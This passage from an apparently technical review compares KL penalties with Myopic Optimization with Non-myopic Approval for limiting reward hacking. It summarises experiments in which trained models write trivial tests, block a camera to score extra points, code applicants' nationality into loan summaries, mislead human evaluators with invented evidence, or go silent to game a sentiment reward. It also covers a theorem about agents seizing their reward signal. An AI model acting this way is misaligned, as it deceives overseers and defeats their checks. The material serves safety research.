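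| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.07 | same as on actions |
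| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as on actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

In all five settings, policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference, and the ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented nearly all of that loss. In traffic, it also achieved 70% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty. In RLHF, it raised the true reward from the reference's 16.37 to 16.81. Policies that drifted without limit did harm in these experiments, so distance and danger were at least loosely related, which is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' statement that the two are "not directly connected".

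KL on actions fails most clearly in the glucose task. None of the 14 penalty strengths tried beat the reference policy, and weak penalties led to results several times worse. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Occupancy includes the glucose levels themselves, and penalising differences in occupancy achieved 86% of the possible improvement. In the pandemic model, KL on actions improved on the reference policy by 0.06, which is about the spread between runs.

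The choice of strength also mattered more than is apparent from the table, because the researchers could pick the best one by its true reward. In traffic, KL on actions scored −1.33 at a strength of 0.00025 and −45.72 at 0.0001. Making the penalty too strong did much less harm, since every strength from 0.00025 up to 0.01 beat the reference. Occupancy penalties showed a similarly sharp drop in traffic, where halving the best strength for KL on occupancy, actions included, lowered the score from −1.25 to −53.39.

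The rule for λ worked reasonably well as a starting point. For the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy, the best strength in traffic, glucose and the gridworld was 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy, which is the value the rule gives when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.98. If the correlation was lower, the rule gives a penalty stronger than the best one, which does less harm than one that is too weak. In the pandemic model, the best strength was a tenth as large.

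RLHF is the setting most like ordinary practice. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers with the reference's. At the penalty strength with the best median result, the KL-trained policies won a median of 51.5% of comparisons, but one of the five runs hacked the reward and won only 12%. The χ² runs all won between 52% and 54%. The χ² policies beat the reference at five penalty strengths covering a hundredfold range, while the KL policies did so at only two.

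However, the comparison is not quite fair to KL. The researchers added the k3 estimator to the loss, and Liu and colleagues showed that, used this way, its push against a response levels off as the response becomes more common. The push from the χ² term keeps growing. A KL penalty with the correct gradient might have closed some of the gap.

### Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning

In these experiments, harm meant a low value of a known true reward. A more direct test is whether a KL penalty stops a model from learning to give harmful answers. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in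 reply to an everyday question.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad examples from four fields, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. The model was trained to imitate the examples, and the penalty compared the two models' predictions on those training texts, unlike the RLHF penalty, which averages over the policy's own outputs. GPT-4o-mini then judged answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training examples.

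| Field of the bad examples | Harmful answers to general questions | The same with a KL penalty | Harmful answers in the trained field | The same with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the harm on general questions in every field. It also reduced incoherent replies to those questions from between 11% and 23% to under 3%. These results are strong evidence in its favour, though each figure comes from a single run. The penalty was much less effective against the harm that the examples taught directly, and more than a third of the answers to medical questions remained harmful. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment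 to spread.

In one of the harmless tasks used to test the penalty's side effects, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty therefore blocked a harmless task while letting through a large share of the bad medical advice. The algebra task requires the model to contradict what it has learned about arithmetic in almost every answer, whereas subtly bad advice can look much like good advice.

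The penalty did less harm in the other tests. On questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in such models' later training, the penalised model scored slightly higher than the unpenalised one, at 44.6% against 41.6%. When the researchers trained a smaller model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one. They regard how much the penalty would reduce performance on realistic tasks as an open question.

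A method that used information about harm did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This cut harm on general questions by 94% on average and did not impede the swapped-operator task. But the resulting model's answers were less coherent than the KL-trained model's, with 11% to 15% incoherent on general questions.

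Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned models on harmless mathematics and programming tasks and measured changes in 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept correction. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted scores by an average of 5 percentage points, and scores improved about as often as they worsened. For the two models that they also trained with a penalty, raising its strength from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty pulled scores back towards those of the original model whether the change had been good or bad. This is useful to a developer who is happy with the original model's behaviour, but a smaller shift does not necessarily make a model safer.

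Reinforcement learning with checkable answers moved the scores much less, by 1.5 points on average. A theorem in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) suggests why. It bounds the change in a model's safety under KL-constrained training by the covariance between safety and success at the task. If the two are independent under the reference, the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the reference. The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion, since

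change in average safety = covariance of safety and exp(r/β) under the reference, divided by Z.

When safety is independent of the reward r, the covariance is zero at every β. A weak penalty is then as safe as a strong one, regardless of the distance.

When harm and reward are not independent, policies at the same distance from the reference can do harm at very different rates. Suppose the reference passes a set of tests in 3% of attempts, and all passes earn the same reward. As β falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to its passing attempts, which is 3.5 nats away. Suppose also that the reference deletes a user's files in 1% of all attempts. If it deletes them in 1% of passing attempts too, the trained policy will delete files in 1% of runs. If it deletes them in 30% of passing attempts, because deletion makes some of the tests pass, the trained policy will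 delete files in 30% of runs, though the distance is still 3.5 nats. A developer could find out which case applies by reading a few hundred of the reference's passing attempts, provided the harm is visible in them.

Real training does not always end at the reference's mix of passing answers, because learning on one prompt changes behaviour on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this effect can make hacks rarer or more common. In a setting where it made them rarer, raising the penalty strength to 0.3 removed the benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference's mix of honest answers and hacks. That pull helps only when the reference's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

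## Whether distance tracks how hard behaviour is to supervise

One of the KL penalty's original purposes was to keep outputs close to the reward model's training data, which helps the scores predict labellers' choices. Farquhar and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that some behaviour is hard to supervise. Even a reward model that predicts labellers' choices perfectly will be wrong wherever the labellers are wrong.

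### Familiar text and checkable text

Policies further from the reference in KL tend to produce outputs less like the reward model's training data, since much of that data resembles the reference's outputs. But the relationship is loose. By the earlier bound on rare events, a policy only 1 nat away can devote a fifth of its responses to a kind that the reference almost never writes. A policy can also be far away while writing nothing unusual. If the reference chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position, a policy that always gives one particular 50-token answer is about 35 nats away, even if the reward model's training data contains many similar answers.

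The KL formula does not depend on how easily a person can check an answer. Suppose the reference model makes each of two errors in 1 of 100 answers to medical questions: it spells "receive" as "recieve", or it reports that a clinical trial found a benefit when the trial found none. A policy that always makes the spelling mistake and a policy that always misreports the trial are both 4.6 nats from the reference. Any reader will notice the misspelling, but checking the claim means finding the trial and working through its results, which could take a day.

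During training, only the reward distinguishes the two mistakes. Suppose the misspelling lowers the score by half a standard deviation because labellers dislike it, and the confident false claim about the trial raises the score by the same amount because they like it. At β = 0.1, the best penalised policy misspells the word in about 1 of 15,000 answers and makes the false claim in 60%. A larger β would make the false claim less common but the misspelling more common. A reward model that gives unfamiliar text low scores would not help either, since neither answer is unfamiliar.

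A policy's errors may still tend to get harder to spot as its distance from the reference grows, because a reference policy trained by imitation may make mistakes that people are used to catching, while optimising for approval favours mistakes that people miss.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of that size wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

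For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on the votes of people comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

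Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, did not know which model had produced each output, and earned more for correct judgments. The table gives the results, but its figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong.

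| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

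Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved in any of them. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not stopped trying.

The initial model's mistakes were often easy to see. Some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. One of their programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and it was clearly organised, which made its mistake easy to find.

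The programming result is somewhat less surprising because the researchers built the reward to resemble the evaluators' habits, and a policy trained to pass simple tests should be good at passing them. The reading result with the general reward model is harder to explain this way, since that reward came from ordinary preference data. Still, evaluators had only three minutes to check a claim against 5,000 tokens, and they would presumably have caught more errors with more time. The models were also small, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

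An automated check did no better than the people. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had detected faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code, but on the programs from this experiment the probe was little better than guessing.

These results partly support the view that distance tracks difficulty, because the policies did become harder to judge as training moved them away from the starting model. But the direction they moved in seems to have mattered a great deal. In a further test with 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself. Those policies also moved away from the starting model and became more accurate, but evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

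The comparison would be more informative if the distances were known. Wen and colleagues name the algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and the software library, but they don't report the strength of any KL penalty or the distance the policies reached. A strong enough penalty would have prevented the misleading answers by keeping the policy where it started, but a developer can't learn from the experiment how strong it would have to be, or whether a penalty was used and failed.

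### How MONA limits planning

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the training incentive for plans whose value the overseer can't see, without trying to measure how hard a policy is to supervise. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise a bad plan, as long as it can't see why the plan's early steps would be useful.

Reward hacking can be divided into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the policy gets a high total reward by following an undesired strategy with at least two necessary steps. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it can react to, so a whole chatbot answer can be a single step. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because there are more possible sequences than single actions,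 and because an early step can corrupt the evidence the overseer later uses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase the expected value of

rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. The later terms make training favour actions that set up future rewards, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA replaces those terms with an approval score, so the action at step i is adjusted to increase only

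rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA as a theorem about incentives. They use a causal diagram and an established result that a policy has an incentive to control something only if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the objective for an action contains no later reward, so no such path extends beyond the current step. The policy still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance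 by making a bad action sound sensible.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes code that has to pass them. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The code earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, so the totals are 1.5 and 1.9. With ordinary reinforcement learning and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this difference of 0.4 multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing trivial tests by e⁴, or about 55. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 0.9 either way, so the reward doesn't favour trivial tests. Adding a KL penalty to MONA keeps the odds the same as the reference model's, which suggests that the two methods could work well together.

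### The test-writing and camera experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built an environment much like this example. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

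Ten runs used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA, with the same rewards. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on hidden, high-quality tests and were worse than MONA's. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests for a sorting problem were ten copies of one test, whose input was the already sorted list from 1 to 5. Its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function.

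The drift began before it was visible in the training curves. At 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing reasonable programs. But for a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the narrower tests for sloppiness.

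Ten identical tests, however, are easy to notice. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can prevent a hack that the training signal does not penalise, but it leaves open whether MONA would also stop one that a careful human reader would miss. The length penalty probably also favoured the hack, because returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it.

The camera experiment uses a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers computed the approval score from how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position.

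The MONA agent used value iteration, which computes the best plan for a given number of steps ahead. It planned one step ahead and never blocked the camera. Hacking became more common as the researchers let the agent plan further. They also added random noise to the approval score. The agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task as the noise increased, but even with large noise, it did well without hacking at some planning horizons.

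Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network, averaging ten runs per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released results. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agents hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the hack. A KL penalty for moving away from that starting policy would have worked against the correction.

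A third experiment, on loan applications, had a similar outcome. Ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in the wording of its summaries, but MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues report no KL penalty in any of these experiments. They say they can't share some proprietary details of how the language models were trained, so a penalty may have been used there. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and did not vary the strength of a penalty, so the results don't show that MONA beats a well-chosen KL penalty, which might also have stopped these particular hacks.

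### Costs and limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing environment, the agent could still have written a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output. The misleading arguments that Wen and colleagues found are also single-step hacks. MONA would have changed nothing there, because the policy was rewarded for a single response and ordinary RLHF already optimises only one step ahead in that setting.

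Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, that step may be very small. A developer can also let the agent optimise rewards a few steps ahead and rely on approval beyond that. This usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which planning one step ahead earns 91 points and planning two steps ahead loses 91.

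The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. At the safe end of the range, the overseer approves only actions that would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful an action will be to the agent. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish and bases approval on the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a frozen model finished the task and its score served as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model.

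An overseer who gets help from a better forecaster runs a similar risk. If the overseer bases approval on a prediction market, traders may notice that a hack will score well and bid accordingly. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it was one.

MONA also misses some good strategies because it gives no credit for merits that the overseer can't see. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert observers first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. A KL penalty similarly misses good strategies, but different ones, because it discourages whatever the reference rarely does, even if the merits are obvious.

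The loss of reward need not be large when the overseer is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. This is because the policy always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is always an option. If the expert is optimal, so is the policy. These proofs concern measured reward and assume perfect optimisation.

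MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that they won't occur. A policy may still take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, or it may have learned to hack before MONA training began.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems, because people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious damage. They advised developers to try improving their monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor misses survives.

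This advice makes it unclear when a developer would adopt the method. If the developer can see long-term hacking, fixing each case may take less effort. If not, the developer sees a definite loss of measured reward and no definite benefit, so better monitoring or a weaker, more trusted model may look like a better use of the same effort.

However, a team could see MONA's benefit without detecting any hacks. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster, and its users might blame the occasional failures on bad luck. If the team also trained a second agent with MONA, it might find that the second agent's code caused fewer failures, even if the team never found out about the missing checks. This seems plausible, but researchers would have to test it on realistic work, and the experiments so far used tasks they had designed to be hackable.

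The agent may also learn to please the overseer without getting anything done. A mistaken approval does limited damage if the overseer sees the history and approves a correction at the next step. It is also probably harder to fool someone about one step than about the result of several weeks' work. But this works only if the steps are small enough to judge, and it helps little if the overseer makes the same mistake every time.

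The experiments also do not compare the trained agent with an overseer model that chooses the actions itself. If the overseer can judge which actions are good, it could also choose them, so MONA is worth using only if the trained agent does better. The MONA agents in the test-writing environment improved during training, but they began with instructions to program badly, and the frozen model that rated their tests did not. Their improvement therefore does not show that they surpassed that model.

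### Approval from a learned model

The approval score in the camera experiment came from an exact calculation of how well the intended policy would do, which no developer has for a real task. Heath replaced this calculation with two simple classifiers trained on recorded runs. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two estimates.

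In the best run with these classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with the exact score. Heath thinks too little training is the likely cause. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole has little chance of pushing in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might make the agent more competent or teach it to exploit errors in the classifiers.

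## Whether distance tracks how surprising behaviour is

Surprise is the item on Farquhar and colleagues' list that a KL distance comes closest to measuring. Information theory defines the *surprisal* of an outcome as minus the logarithm of its probability, so rarer outcomes have a higher surprisal. A KL distance is the difference between two averages of it:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = average of −log ρ(y|x) minus average of −log π(y|x), over responses y that π itself writes.

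The first average is high when the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference. The second removes the part that comes from variety alone, since a policy that writes many different texts gives each a low probability. Both averages use the models' probabilities, which may not match what the policy's supervisors expect.

### Move 37 and line breaks

AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol was the 37th of their second game. Google estimated from its data that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says it changed his mind about whether the program was creative. If the reference policy imitates human players, a policy that always plays this move is 9.2 nats from the reference in that position.

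Now suppose that a reference model separates paragraphs with either one line break or two, each half the time, and that a trained policy always uses one. Over twenty paragraphs this comes to 13.9 nats. Most readers wouldn't notice the change, yet by KL distance it is half as large again as the most famous move in the history of computer Go. (This assumes that the reference chooses afresh each time. A real language model tends to continue in whichever style a text began, and then the whole habit might add little more than 0.69 nats.)

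The two cases differ in where the distance comes from. Imagine sorting all possible texts by the plan they carry out, so that texts which differ only in wording or layout fall into the same group. By the same algebra as in the bound on rare events,

KL over texts = KL over plans + average KL over the wordings of each plan.

The distance comes entirely from the first term for move 37 and entirely from the second for the line breaks, but the penalty applies to the sum of the two. It can therefore overstate how unusual a plan is by any amount, but it can't understate it. This is an advantage, because if the reference predicted people's behaviour accurately, a policy could not adopt a plan that people almost never follow without moving far from the reference. The developer would still have to work out whether a distance of 14 nats came from an odd plan or from line breaks.

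Some surprising behaviour is visible only across many texts. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary noted a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same figures, it warned of very little disposable income. Each summary looks ordinary until it is compared with the other, when the difference is alarming. If the reference would use each tone half the time, a policy that uses tone as a code is 0.69 nats away on each application. The total over a hundred applications would be 69 nats, but developers average the distance over prompts, so they would see 0.69.

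### What an imitator leaves possible

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. A reference policy trained by imitation predicts what its demonstrators would do, and a careful predictor does not give an action zero probability just because it is missing from the training data. Training with a KL penalty can then make that action common.

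Their argument concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor. It holds a large collection of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and raises the weights of those that predicted past actions well. Its own prediction ξ is the weighted average:

ξ(next action | past) = sum over models ν of [ weight of ν given the past × ν(next action | past) ].

In the version they study, called Solomonoff induction, the collection contains every model that a computer program can express. A model's starting weight halves with each extra bit of program length, so simpler models start with more weight.

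Suppose such a predictor has seen a clerk answer 10,000 letters, all in English, and then a letter arrives in Icelandic. One program predicts that the clerk will answer it in the usual way. Another makes the same predictions for English letters but predicts that the clerk will answer Icelandic ones with a blank sheet, which the real clerk would never do. Both programs fit the record equally well, because it contains no Icelandic letters. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it started with about a millionth of the first program's weight, and that ratio has not changed.

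A trained policy that sends blank sheets is then about 13.9 nats from the predictor, the same as for the twenty line breaks. Nearly all of that distance comes from the first Icelandic letter, although a person who knew the clerk would find the tenth blank sheet at least as strange as the first. The predictor uses earlier actions as evidence about the clerk, even when the trained policy took them, so after one blank sheet the second program has most of the weight and further blank sheets add almost nothing to the distance.

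Cohen and colleagues also prove that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the demonstrator. In their proof, the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it occasionally, say 1% of the time. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes takes the action that the demonstrator never takes.

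The divergence is infinite only if the demonstrator never takes the action. If the demonstrator took it once in a billion times, an imitator that took it 1% of the time would be only 0.15 nats away. The difference between the two matters more once training makes the action more common. A policy that always takes it is 4.6 nats from the imitator and 20.7 from the demonstrator, so a limit of 5 nats would allow that policy if measured from the imitator but not if measured from the demonstrator.

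Such gaps are likely because imitation training minimises the forward divergence, from demonstrator to imitator. This divergence barely increases when the imitator puts a little extra probability on actions that the demonstrator never takes, and the trained policy may concentrate on those actions.

### A theorem about new situations

The main theorem concerns an agent that acts for a long time without restarting, after an initial period in which trusted people chose the actions. At some point an event E happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is then a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose total KL distance from the predictor, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

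[ d + K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) ] × log 2 nats.

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a fixed amount of code for carrying out a search. The target is a number that tells the search when a policy is good enough. (The published statement divides by log 2, which is still correct but about twice as loose as the proof allows.)

The proof generalises the example of the clerk. Every program in the predictor's collection has a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, the variant searches for a policy with a reward above the target and predicts that the demonstrator will follow it. The extra instructions take Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in square brackets, so the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two programs make the same predictions before E, so evidence from before E cannot change the ratio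 of their weights.

Every program in the collection has such a variant, so when E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. They all predict the same high-reward policy, so the predictor assigns any sequence of actions that policy takes at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy assigns it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the predictor's is therefore at most Δ × log 2, however long the agent acts.

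The bound does not depend on the demonstrators' character. It would be the same even if they would never behave like this in any circumstances. An agent also doesn't need to act at once. It can copy the reference, which uses none of its KL budget, until something new happens, and then switch.

High reward is a problem only if the reward is imperfect, which Cohen and colleagues assume. They worry mainly about an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. Because "do whatever scores highest" is a short instruction, the theorem implies that a policy following it is available at a modest distance.

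More training data does little to solve the problem. It affects the bound only through K(E), which tends to rise with more data because the simplest events are the most likely to have happened already. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", which take little more code than the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple new event still to come.

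This proof allows the event to be extremely far in the future, so it is less alarming than it sounds, but a more practical version leads to a similar conclusion. Specifying a particular step t takes about log₂ t bits, so a thousand times as much experience adds only about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. This is the same logarithmic rate as in the budget rule that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of preference comparisons. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

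How much the theorem matters depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to 14 bits, which is far too few to describe a planning program, so the theorem has little bearing on a chatbot with that budget for each conversation. It matters more for an agent that runs for a long time. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bytes, the bound would be about 5,500 nats. At the target of 0.15 nats per token in *Pixelis*, a policy would accumulate that much in 37,000 tokens.

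### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested a real language model for a similar weakness. They simulated conversations between a teacher and a student, each ending after 256 tokens. Mixtral-8x7B, which had only been pretrained, wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The teacher's reference policy was also Mixtral. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive a small sentiment classifier scored the reply.

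They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty with a fixed β. When the penalty was weak, the policy eventually found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning much. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

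The teacher learned to send empty turns. The student's next turn then tended to be empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Keeping turns short also fitted in more of them, and so more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher reliably established this mutual silence and then switched from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for even more. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the teacher used almost all of it to encourage silence, which worked some of the time.

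Most of the distance arose in the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral would have predicted another, so continued silence added little to the distance. In one printed conversation, the student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher does not answer. Cohen and colleagues guess that fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data have a teacher who keeps responding to such remarks with silence, though nobody has measured this. If they are right, a policy that always did so would be more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, even when it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

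The network's design may partly explain why the policy used so much of its budget early. At the start of training, the network's target was to use one-sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token, and a policy that met this target would use nearly two-thirds of its budget within 16 tokens. But the design can't explain why silence continued once the budget was nearly gone. By then the policy had to stay very close to Mixtral's predictions, so those predictions must have made silence likely.

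Cohen and colleagues then trained the policies further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average distance per token but did not reduce the teacher's share of empty replies, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A longer conversation has more turns after the switch to silence, and those turns add hardly any KL distance. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, 0.039 nats per token, but it is enough to establish silence far more reliably. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL distance rather than distance per token.

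To compare the policies, Cohen and colleagues showed pairs of conversations to GPT-3.5-turbo and asked which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy that had moved less.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
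| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The judge was a weak model by current standards, but a better one seems very unlikely to prefer the silent teacher. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers little of the theory. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple *because* it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this step. Also, no unprecedented event in the conversations triggered the change.

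The choice of reference probably also made the hack easier, because an instruction-tuned model, the usual reference, might be less likely to continue a run of blank replies. A single environment with six usable runs can't establish how common the effect is, but it does show that 10 nats, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task, can be enough to turn a conversation into something no teacher would produce.

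Cohen and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism helps explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The formulaic "pls halp" summaries fit this idea, since a formula is a simple pattern that a language model will continue once it has started. But errors that depend on quality can also make the true reward fall, even without uncertainty in the imitator.

### Why not another distance

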